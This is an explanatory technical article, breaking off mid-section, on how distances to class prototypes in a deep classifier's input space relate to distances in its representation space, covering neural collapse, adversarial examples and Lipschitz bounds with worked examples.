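# Input distance and representation distance from class prototypes in deep classifiers

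## What it means for an input to be near a class prototype

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its many layers of simple arithmetic turn the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, which a final layer uses to choose the class. Training tends to bring the representations of each class together, so a single point, the class's prototype, can stand for the whole class. Several methods for explaining predictions, or for guaranteeing them against tampering, rely on distances to prototypes. These methods work best if an input near a prototype also has a representation near it, with the two distances roughly proportional. Whether this holds depends on what "prototype" and "near" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one way.

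### Inputs, representations and distances

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional input space. Experiments usually use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 such images in ten classes.

Dean and Sarkar (2024), in *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting*, split a classifier into two functions. A feature extractor, φ, maps an input x to its representation φ(x). A classification layer then maps φ(x) to one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. "Representation" usually means the output of the layer just before the classification layer. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, describes a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10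 whose last hidden layer holds 64 numbers, so φ maps the 3,072 numbers in each image to 64.

Two measures of distance recur. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly for the same change. Digital images store 256 brightness levels per value, so a shift of eight levels is a change of 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value in an image with 3,072 values shifts by that much, the ℓ∞ distance is still 0.031, but the ℓ2 distance is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is the largest ℓ2 distance possible when no value changes by more than 8/255.

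*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual limits on changes to CIFAR images, 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 128/255 (about 0.50) in ℓ2. Neither limit is stricter for every kind of change. Changing every colour value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but moves the image about three and a half times as far as the ℓ2 limit allows. The ℓ2 limit, however, lets a single colour value change by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit does not.

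The stretch ratio links the two spaces. It is the distance between two representations divided by the distance between the two inputs, so it depends on the units of both. Multiplying every representation by ten makes every stretch ratio ten times larger but doesn't change which prototype is nearest. Preprocessing the inputs can also change the ratio. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, divide each colour channel of their CIFAR-10 images by its standard deviation, which lengthens every input distance. Two networks with stretch ratios of 10 and 40 in different experiments may therefore be equally sensitive.

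### Class means, learned vectors and examples

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) remark in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that "prototype" is an overloaded word. It has three main uses in this field.

The commonest is the **class mean**, the average representation of a class's training examples. For a class c with n examples,

μ_c = (1/n) · [φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)].

A simple decision rule assigns x to the class whose mean is closest to φ(x). In neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, representations cluster so tightly around their class means that this rule agrees with the network's own classification layer. Representations in large pretrained models are less tightly clustered. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) uses "centroid" and "prototype" interchangeably for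 the class mean, and measures how far examples scatter around it in DINOv3, a vision model with seven billion parameters. Across the thousand ImageNet classes, the typical distance from an example to its class mean ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 times the mean's distance from the origin.

A **learned vector** is a point in representation space that training moves directly. Li and colleagues built a network for handwritten digits that compresses 784 pixel values into 40 numbers, and placed 15 prototype vectors at random in that 40-dimensional space. One term in the training objective pulls each vector towards at least one encoded training image, and another pulls each encoded image towards at least one vector. Without the first term, a prototype would not have to correspond to anything a person could look at. Dean and Sarkar prove that their learned vectors converge to the class means if training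 succeeds in minimising the distance between each vector and its class's representations.

An **example prototype** is an input w whose representation φ(w) stands for the class. The input may be a chosen training image or, as in the system of Khan and colleagues, an image whose pixels are adjusted during training while the network stays fixed. In both cases the prototype has a position in input space and in representation space, so one can compare ‖x − w‖ with ‖φ(x) − φ(w)‖ directly.

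That comparison is not available for a class mean, because a class mean need not be the representation of any input. Take a toy network with one input number and two output numbers, φ(x) = (cos x, sin x). Every representation lies on a circle of radius one centred at (0, 0). The inputs 0 and π have representations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose mean is (0, 0), so no input has this mean as its representation. Averaging the inputs first does not solve the problem, because their average, π/2, has representation (0, 1), which is one unit from the mean. The same difficulty arises in kernel methods, which also map inputs into a feature space. According to *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), an input that maps exactly to a given feature vector typically does not exist there, and one has to settle for an approximation.

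So "distance from the prototype in input space" has a plain meaning only for example prototypes. For a class mean or a learned vector somebody has to add a convention, and there are several to choose from:

- *Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (2026) ranks a class's training examples by how close their representations come to the class mean, and takes the closest few as stand-ins.
- Li and colleagues train a decoder, a second network that turns representations back into images, and let it draw each learned vector.
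- A computer search can adjust an input until its representation matches the target.

According to *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), there is generally a set of matching inputs rather than a single one. Which one the search returns depends on its starting point, its path and any added preference for natural-looking images. Yousefzadeh makes the choice explicit by asking for the matching image closest to a reference image, so the result may change with the reference.

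An input can be near one of these stand-ins and far from another. For class means, it is usually cleaner to compare pairs of real inputs than to use the input-space distance to the prototype. The experimenter changes an image by a known amount, then measures how far its representation moves and whether it stays near its class mean.

### What "proportionally close" could mean

Strict proportionality would mean that every stretch ratio equals the same constant, so that representation space is a scaled copy of input space. Trained classifiers do not have this property, and there is little reason to want it, because a classifier should separate two similar-looking animals of different species and ignore a change of background. People instead assert one of three weaker claims.

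The first is an **upper bound on the stretch ratio**: small input changes cause small representation changes. In symbols, for some number L,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L that satisfies the inequality is the Lipschitz constant of φ. It is global if the inequality holds for all pairs of inputs and local if it holds only in a neighbourhood, such as all x′ within a distance r of a given x. The local version is often enough, because a photograph classifier doesn't need to behave well on every possible image of random noise.

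The second claim is a **lower bound on the stretch ratio**: different inputs stay apart. For some m greater than zero,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≥ m · ‖x − x′‖.

A map that satisfies both inequalities is bi-Lipschitz. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, want the upper bound to keep φ from changing too much in response to meaningless pixel noise, and the lower bound to keep it from giving an unfamiliar input the same representation as a familiar one. The shared representation would leave the classifier confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Ordinary training enforces neither bound. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, write that input distance and representation distance have no set relationship in an unconstrained network.

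The two bounds are independent. The upper bound can hold where the lower bound fails, as with φ(x) = max(0, x), the operation that many networks apply after each layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. No pair of inputs moves farther apart, so the upper bound holds everywhere with L = 1. But −1 and −100 both map to 0, so their stretch ratio is zero and no positive m can satisfy the lower bound. If −1 is the example prototype of a class, then −100 has the same representation as the prototype although it lies 99 units away. The upper bound ensures that inputs near −1 have representations near 0, but a representation near 0 need not come from an input near −1.

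The upper bound can also fail while the lower bound holds. Let φ(x) = x for negative x and x + 1 otherwise. φ never shrinks distances, so the lower bound holds with m = 1. But it maps inputs on opposite sides of zero to points at least one unit apart, however close the inputs are, so no finite L satisfies the upper bound.

The third claim, **agreement with human similarity**, is that inputs with close representations look alike to a person. No inequality about φ can settle this, because it also depends on human judgement. Pixel distance is a poor substitute for that judgement. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation can move a picture a long way in pixel distance while leaving it looking almost the same, and that erasing a few important edges can change what people see while changing the pixels only slightly. Representation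 distance is not necessarily better. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with human judgements of small image changes, and its results caution against defining a "small change" by either deep-network representations or pixel p-norms such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

A deeper obstacle is that human similarity may not be a distance at all. A distance is the same in both directions and does not depend on what else is in view. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgements are neither symmetric nor independent of context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of context with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who had a picture of a deer in view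 picked the canoe, since the other two contain animals. Letting the context picture reweight the similarities improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%. A distance can therefore still fit people well once context sets the weight of each dimension, but a network that computes one fixed φ(x) for each image and compares the results with one fixed distance can match people only on average over contexts.

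### Adversarial examples as a test of the upper bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong class, they looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 length such that the classifier assigns x + r to that class and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Later work more often sets a size limit ε and looks for the change within it that most increases the classifier's training loss.

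*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Random noise is a far weaker test. In one experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in a small network, but deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every image. The Lipschitz constant is also a worst-case quantity, the largest stretch ratio over all pairs of inputs, so adversarial examples bear on it and random noise mostly does not.

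Suppose a classifier picks the nearest class mean, two means lie 10 units apart, and φ(x) sits exactly on the first. The boundary between the two classes is then 5 units away. If a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 moves the input into the second class, its representation must move at least 5 units, so the stretch ratio for that pair is at least 10. Every adversarial example gives a lower bound on L in this way. It shows that L is too large, given the spacing of the classes, for the upper bound on representation distance to rule out a change of class at that distance from that input, but it does not show that L is infinite.

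On the standard benchmarks, such changes do not push an image into a region that belongs to another class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the closest two images with different labels in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.031. A classifier could in principle keep its answer constant within that limit around every training image without contradicting any label.

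Adversarial examples test only the upper bound. They provide little evidence about whether the representations of different inputs stay apart, since a network that gave every image the same representation would never change its prediction. A failed attack is weak evidence that the upper bound holds, because the search for the worst change is approximate and a stronger search may succeed. A guarantee requires a proved limit on L.

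## How training gathers each class around a centre

A class mean is an average, so it exists in any network, even an untrained one. It summarises its class well when the class's representations are close to it relative to the distance to the other class means. Training tends to produce this arrangement, even though the usual training objective has no term that measures it.

### Pull and push

The classification layer has a weight vector w_c and a scalar bias b_c for each class c. The score of class c is w_c · φ(x) + b_c. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives a probability p_c for each class. Cross-entropy, the most common objective for training classifiers, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It falls towards zero as p_y approaches 1.

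Training lowers this loss in small steps. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_k for any other class k, which follows from the softmax derivatives in *FedDr+* (2024). Each score in turn depends on φ(x) through its weight vector, so the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

(1 − p_y) · w_y − Σ p_k · w_k, summed over the wrong classes k.

*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) calls the part of a gradient step that moves a representation toward its own class's weight vector the "pull", and the part that moves it away from the other classes' weight vectors the "push". Suppose a network gives an image of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The step moves the image's representation by a multiple of 0.3 w_cat − 0.2 w_dog − 0.1 w_frog. When the probability for cat reaches 0.99, the coefficient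 of w_cat falls to 0.01, but it never reaches zero, because softmax never outputs exactly 1. Representations therefore keep moving after the network has classified every training image correctly.

Training also moves each weight vector w_c towards the representations of its own class and away from those of other classes. All the representations of a class therefore move towards one shared vector as it moves towards them.

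This explains why a class's representations end up in a common direction, but not why they should meet at one point. A penalty on size supplies the missing step. Hold the classification layer fixed, and suppose training also penalises the squared length of each representation. Cross-entropy is a convex function of φ(x), which means that its value at the average of several representations is never more than the average of its values. Replacing every representation in a class with the class mean therefore cannot raise the average loss. It does reduce the penalty, because

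average ‖φ(x)‖² = ‖μ_c‖² + average ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖².

Any scatter around the mean adds to the penalty without lowering the loss, so the best arrangement has none.

The argument assumes that each representation can take any value, regardless of the image it came from. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed this simplification in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, and most proofs of collapse use some version of it.

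### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at what happens when training continues past the point of zero training error. They used three network architectures and seven standard datasets, and named the resulting pattern neural collapse. To state it, write C for the number of classes, μ_G for the average of the class means, and m_c = μ_c − μ_G for a centred class mean. The pattern has four parts:

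1. **Scatter within classes vanishes.** For every training example x of class c, φ(x) → μ_c. Since the units of φ are arbitrary, researchers compare the scatter with the spacing of the means, for instance by dividing the average of ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² by the average of ‖m_c‖².
2. **The means spread out evenly.** All the lengths ‖m_c‖ approach one value r, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred means approaches −1/(C − 1).
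3. **The weights line up with the means.** Each w_c approaches γ · m_c, with the same positive number γ for every class.
4. **The classifier picks the nearest mean.** The class with the highest score w_c · φ(x) + b_c becomes the class with the smallest distance ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖.

The cosine in the second property follows from a short calculation. Centred means always sum to zero. If they all have length r and every pair makes the same angle θ, then

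0 = ‖m_1 + … + m_C‖² = C · r² + C(C − 1) · r² · cos θ,

so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes this is −1/9, and θ is about 96.4 degrees. No arrangement of ten vectors of equal length can make every angle wider, because the squared length of their sum would have to be negative. Two classes would sit at 180 degrees and three at 120, while a thousand classes would be almost perpendicular, at 90.06 degrees. The arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so ten classes fit easily into a representation of 64 numbers.

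With ten classes, any two class means are √(2 + 2/9) · r, or about 1.49r, apart. A representation less than half that distance (about 0.75r) from one mean must therefore be closer to it than to any other.

### When a linear layer picks the nearest centre

The fourth property is partly a matter of algebra. Expanding the squared distance from φ = φ(x) to a class mean gives

‖φ − μ_c‖² = ‖φ‖² − 2 μ_c · φ + ‖μ_c‖².

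The term ‖φ‖² is the same for every class and cannot affect the choice. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest value of

μ_c · φ − ½‖μ_c‖².

Choosing the nearest class mean is a linear rule in any network and at any stage of training, because it is equivalent to choosing the class with the highest linear score, with weight vector μ_c and bias −½‖μ_c‖². A trained linear layer does not necessarily choose the nearest class mean, since its weights and biases can differ from these. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number or adding the same vector to every weight vector w_c does not change the predicted class, so centred means work as well as uncentred ones if the biases match.

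If all the class means are equally far from the origin, the term ½‖μ_c‖² is the same for every class, and equal biases give the nearest-mean rule. If the distances differ, equal biases no longer give that rule. For example, if representations have a single coordinate and the means of classes A and B are 1 and 3, a representation at 1.2 is nearer to A's mean. But with weights 1 and 3 and no biases, A scores 1.2 and B scores 3.6, so the layer picks B. The correct biases, −0.5 and −4.5, change the scores to 0.7 and −0.9, so the layer picks A.

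A bias can also move a boundary that would otherwise lie halfway between two class means. Suppose the means have equal length, are 10 units apart and serve as the weight vectors. If class A's bias is 10 larger than class B's, the boundary moves one unit towards B, so it lies 6 units from A's mean and 4 from B's. An input whose representation lies between the means, 4.5 units from B's, then gets the label A, although B's mean is nearer.

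Late in training, a classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule can agree almost perfectly. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), networks with six hidden layers trained on four image datasets disagreed with the rule on roughly 90% of training images before training and on fewer than 0.1% at the end. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) takes the first three properties of neural collapse from training inputs but defines the fourth, this agreement, on held-out ones. Even when the classifier and the rule agree on a held-out input, both may be wrong, and the input's representation may still lie far from every class mean.

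### How close trained networks come

The ratio of within-class to between-class variance in the 2020 experiments depends heavily on the task. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), it is about 0.0001 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps for an image network and a language network, each tested on two datasets. The ratio was still not approaching zero after more than three times as many steps.

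*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* holds that inspection of real representations does not support the collapse hypothesis. That is fair for exact collapse in ordinary networks, but too strong for the trend towards it. *MahaVar* (2026), which uses distances to class means to detect unfamiliar inputs, points out that the geometric patterns of collapse appear across many architectures well before training has fully converged. The trend also depends on how variability is measured. In *Topological Neural Collapse*'s experiments, the variance ratio fell by two to three orders of magnitude, while a topological measure of variability within classes rose, ending on CIFAR-100 at about five times its initial value.

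Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, explain why collapse is incomplete. The last layers of a network receive representations from earlier layers and are limited in how far they can rearrange them. Their model therefore adds a penalty, β‖φ − φ₀‖², for moving a representation away from its value φ₀ at an earlier layer. Merging a class into one point incurs this penalty, so some scatter can remain. For large β, they prove that the later representations scatter less within each class than the earlier ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, saw a matching pattern in a small network for digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least.

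A second obstacle lies in the objective. Cross-entropy depends on the lengths of representations and weight vectors as well as on the angles between them, so training can lower the loss by making correct scores larger without improving the arrangement. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, remove this freedom. They rescale every representation and every weight vector to length 1, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere (a hypersphere, in many dimensions), and drop the biases. The weight vectors then act as learned prototypes. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

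‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 u · v,

so the highest score always belongs to the nearest prototype. The complications of bias and unequal length disappear by construction, at every stage of training.

An earlier loss of this type, NormFace, compares each image with all the class prototypes. The first of two new losses, NTCE, compares each prototype with all the images in a training batch, which provides many more wrong answers to push away from. The second, NONL, also leaves images of the same class out of the pushing term, because otherwise the loss would push them away from their own prototype. The results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, show how much the geometry changes:

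| Training loss | Accuracy (%) | Spread of class means (ideal: 99) | Squared distance to own weight vector | Squared distance within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1 | 57.1 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| NormFace | 72.4 | 96.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| NTCE | 72.9 | 99.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| NONL | 73.6 | 99.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The spread column gives the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the means extend. The three geometric columns describe training data. Most of the tightening comes from rescaling the vectors, since NormFace already achieves it. Typical distances within a class, the square roots of the figures in the last column, shrink by a factor of about four, but accuracy rises by at most 1.5 percentage points. Most of the accuracy therefore seems not to depend on tight clusters around the prototypes.

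### Collapse on inputs the network has not seen

Explanations and guarantees usually concern new inputs, so the gathering of training representations is only indirectly relevant to them. Hui and colleagues distinguish two forms of collapse on new data. In the weak form, the network maps every new input to one of the C class points, though perhaps the wrong one. In the strong form, it maps each input to the point of its most probable class. The strong form is too much to expect, because collapse on training data can occur with any number of examples. If strong collapse on new data could too, ten training images would be enough to produce the best possible classifier.

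Neither form occurred in their experiments. They trained several architectures on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, long enough for the training error to reach zero. Scatter on the training images fell towards zero in many but not all settings, while scatter on the test images levelled off well above zero. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images left the test representations more tightly gathered at the end of training and the training representations less so.

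Other researchers are more optimistic about collapse on unseen data. AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about follow-up work to the original study, reports collapse on test data as well, "but at a much slower rate". *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap between the within-class variance of the whole population and that of the training sample is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class, so quadrupling n halves the bound. More data brings new inputs closer to their class mean. This does not contradict Hui and colleagues, who keep the number of examples fixed and train for longer, which need not have the same effect.

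### Structure that survives inside the clusters

Exact collapse would erase every difference between the representations of inputs in the same class. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If all inputs in a group had the same representation, a classifier using only those representations could identify the original kind at most 20% of the time.

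Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) ran a similar test in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five dissimilar pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a network on the merged labels until its representations formed five tight clusters. Exact collapse would have limited accuracy on the original ten classes to 50%, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. The researchers split each cluster in two automatically, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting groups. When they matched the groups to the original classes in the way that gave the highest accuracy, the classifier reached 93% on the original test set, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels.

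The subclusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data, and they reflected recognisable similarities. When the network learned the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together inside their group but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. The effect appeared in two families of architecture, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG.

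The free-variable models cannot produce this structure, because they do not include the images. Two photographs with the same label are interchangeable in these models, whether they are near-duplicates or have nothing in common. Tirer and colleagues include earlier representations but not the pixels. The proofs of collapse therefore predict where representations end up given their labels, but not how distances between inputs relate to distances between representations.

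Whether collapse makes a network less useful for a new task seems to depend on the task. Hui and colleagues found that more collapse on coarse labels led to worse results after retraining on finer labels. Koromilas and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to eight other image datasets. Networks trained with NONL averaged 70.7%, compared with 67.0% for cross-entropy. They acknowledge that this advantage may not hold when the new task is to separate subclasses within a coarse class.

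### Centres in models that stay scattered

Large pretrained models do not collapse, but their class means still classify well. Avidan and colleagues tested 36 models of images, sound and text by assigning each input to the class mean whose direction best matched its representation. A linear classifier trained on the same representations was more accurate by an average of 4.7 percentage points for vision models, 6.3 for language models that predict the next word, 8.8 for audio models and 12.1 for language models that fill in a masked word. The class means therefore contain most, but not all, of the information a linear classifier can use.

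Distance to the class mean was a poor guide to errors. In the vision model DINOv3, 89 ImageNet classes had almost the same relative scatter, 1.2 to 1.3 times the length of each class's mean, but their accuracies ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. In the Qwen3 family of language models, average scatter grew slightly from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy rose from 41% to 57%.

Accuracy depended on the direction of the scatter. The researchers took each class in DINOv3 and rotated its representations at random around their own mean. This preserved each representation's distance from its class mean and the distances between means, yet accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of 1/64, so after the rotation almost none of an image's displacement from its class mean points towards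 a rival class. Before the rotation, a good deal of it points towards only a few rivals. On average, about 14 of the other 999 classes between them were the closest competitor for 90% of a class's images.

Some of those rivals look alike to a person, such as leopards and jaguars. Others only appear in the same scenes, such as "plate" for "king crab" and "stage" for "flute".

### What a small distance to a class mean tells about an input

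If the weights and biases match the class means, the network will predict a class whenever the representation is less than half as far from that class's mean as the nearest other class mean is. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, this threshold is about 0.75r. The prediction can still be wrong, since, as Hui and colleagues note, one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training data and classifies new inputs at random.

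A small representation distance from the class prototype also does not show that the input is close to the class's training images in pixel space. Under exact collapse, two very different training photographs of the same class have identical representations, so their stretch ratio is zero, which violates any lower distance bound. A small representation distance is also weak evidence of visual likeness. The network trained on merged labels put aeroplanes and dogs in the same tight cluster because they shared a label, and only much smaller distances within the cluster separated them.

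What one can say about a typical input is statistical. Dean and Sarkar bound the chance that a randomly drawn example of a class strays in angle from its class mean. Let V be the variance, within the class, of the cosine between an example's representation and the mean. Let D be 1 minus the average cosine between that mean and the other class means. The probability that an example's cosine falls at least D below the class average is then at most

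V / (V + D²).

With a standard deviation of 0.1 (V = 0.01) and D = 0.5, the bound is about 4%. It applies to images drawn at random from the class, so it does not limit the effect of a deliberately chosen change to one of them. The formula does not include the distance between two inputs.

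## Upper bounds on how far a representation can move from its prototype

A bound on the effect of a deliberately chosen change must hold for every input, however unlikely. The Lipschitz constant L gives such a bound, because changing an input by a distance δ moves its representation by at most L · δ. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the representation to any fixed point, including any prototype, also changes by at most L · δ.

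### Global and local constants

The global Lipschitz constant of φ is

L = sup ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of different inputs,

where "sup", the supremum, means the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The local constant at x with radius r, which considers only inputs within r of x, is never larger than L and can be much smaller. For φ(x) = x² on the numbers from −10 to 10, the stretch ratio of a pair is |x + x′|, so the global constant is 20. At x = 0 with radius 0.1, the local constant is 0.1.

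For a function of one number, L is the steepest slope. For a function with many inputs and outputs, the equivalent of the slope is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The largest singular value of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) starts from a theorem that L is the supremum of the Jacobian's largest singular value over all inputs.

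### Multiplying the layers

A standard network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Subtracting two outputs cancels b, so the layer stretches distances by at most ‖W‖. The most common activation function, ReLU, applies max(0, x) to each coordinate and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Other activation functions also have small constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give about 1.13 for GELU. They also correct earlier papers that gave 1 for sigmoid and softmax, whose true constants are 1/4 and 1/2.

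If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then applying f and then g gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this step through K linear layers with ReLUs between them gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

The product bound takes little computation but can be far too large. Suppose a network applies W₁ = diag(2, 0.5), then ReLU, then W₂ = diag(0.5, 2). Each matrix has a largest singular value of 2, so the bound is 4. But an input (x₁, x₂) becomes (max(0, 2x₁), max(0, 0.5x₂)) after the ReLU and (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)) at the output. This is the same function as a single ReLU, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

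The product bound assumes the worst case, in which consecutive layers stretch the same direction most. In the example, these directions are at right angles. Scaman and Virmaux calculate how much the bound typically overestimates when the directions are random, the layers are wide and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest. Each activation layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about π, so for five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the product is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

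They also measured the gap in trained networks. Their synthetic data had only two numbers per input, so they could search a grid for the steepest point. In a ten-layer network, the grid search found a constant of about 17, while the product bound was 19,248. A refined bound that accounts for how neighbouring layers align was still 2,463. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the product bound was 36 million and the refined estimate was 5.5 million. The AlexNet product bound allows an input change of 0.001 to move the output by up to 36,000 units, so it rules out almost nothing.

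Tighter bounds are possible for small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) turns the estimation of the Lipschitz constant into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. On networks trained for MNIST digits, the resulting bounds were almost equal to the true constant.

### From the constant to a distance from the prototype

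An example prototype w is itself an input, so the definition of L applies directly:

‖φ(x) − φ(w)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − w‖.

A class mean need not be the representation of any input, but it is an average over the training inputs x₁, …, x_n of the class. The difference φ(x) − μ_c is therefore the average of the differences φ(x) − φ(x_i). Since the length of an average is never more than the average length,

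‖φ(x) − μ_c‖ ≤ (1/n) · Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖ ≤ L · (1/n) · Σ ‖x − x_i‖.

In words, the representation's distance from the class mean is at most L times the average distance from x to the class's training inputs.

This bound stays positive even when x is the average of the training inputs, because the average lies some distance from those inputs. The earlier circle example has φ(x) = (cos x, sin x), training inputs 0 and π, and L = 1. The average input lies π/2 from each training input, so the bound is about 1.57, while the actual distance to the class mean is 1.

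Neural collapse allows a different bound. For any single training input x_i of the class, the triangle inequality gives

‖φ(x) − μ_c‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x_i‖ + ‖φ(x_i) − μ_c‖.

Under collapse, the last term approaches zero for every training input, leaving L times the distance to the nearest training input. The same inequality holds with a learned vector in place of μ_c.

These are only upper bounds, so halving an input's distance to an example prototype halves the bound, but the representation distance need not halve and can even grow. For example, if φ(x) = sin x, which has L = 1, and the prototype is w = 0, then at x = π the bound is 3.14 but the representation distance is 0. At x = π/2, the bound halves to 1.57, but the representation distance rises to 1.

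### Why the exact constant is hard to find

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for two linear layers with one layer of ReLUs between them, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every such network unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any one on–off pattern, the network acts as a single matrix, whose largest singular value is easy to compute. But 20 ReLUs have about a million possible patterns and 64 have more than 10¹⁹, and any of them could give the largest value. Luo and colleagues review a result showing that even approximating L is intractable in general under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

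Local constants are often easier to bound, because only some ReLUs can switch within a small neighbourhood. Fast-Lip, covered in the review by Luo and colleagues, sorts the ReLUs into those that must stay on, those that must stay off and those that may switch. It then assumes the worst case for the last group, which gives a true upper bound. CLEVER samples points near x, records the size of the gradient at each and fits an extreme-value distribution to estimate the maximum. A third method starts from a point near x and adjusts it step by step to maximise the stretch ratio. Neither CLEVER nor the stepwise search guarantees an upper bound.

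Estimating the Lipschitz constant from sampled pairs gives too low a value unless the sample includes a pair with the largest stretch ratio. Suppose φ is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.501 and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. But the inputs 0.25 and 0.75 have a stretch ratio of only 2, and two inputs on the same side of the slope have a ratio of 0. The estimate is correct only if the sample includes two inputs on the slope.

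The same thing happened in Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network. The grid search found 17.1, while an estimate from the data gave 10.0 and simulated annealing, a randomised search, gave 5.8. That network had only two inputs, and sampling is likely to miss far more in an image space of 3,072 dimensions. A training penalty on the stretch ratios of sampled pairs therefore doesn't prove an upper bound, even if it makes the network smoother.

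### Accuracy requires some stretch

Suppose two inputs of different classes lie a distance r apart, and the network places their representations R apart. Their stretch ratio is R/r, so

L ≥ R/r.

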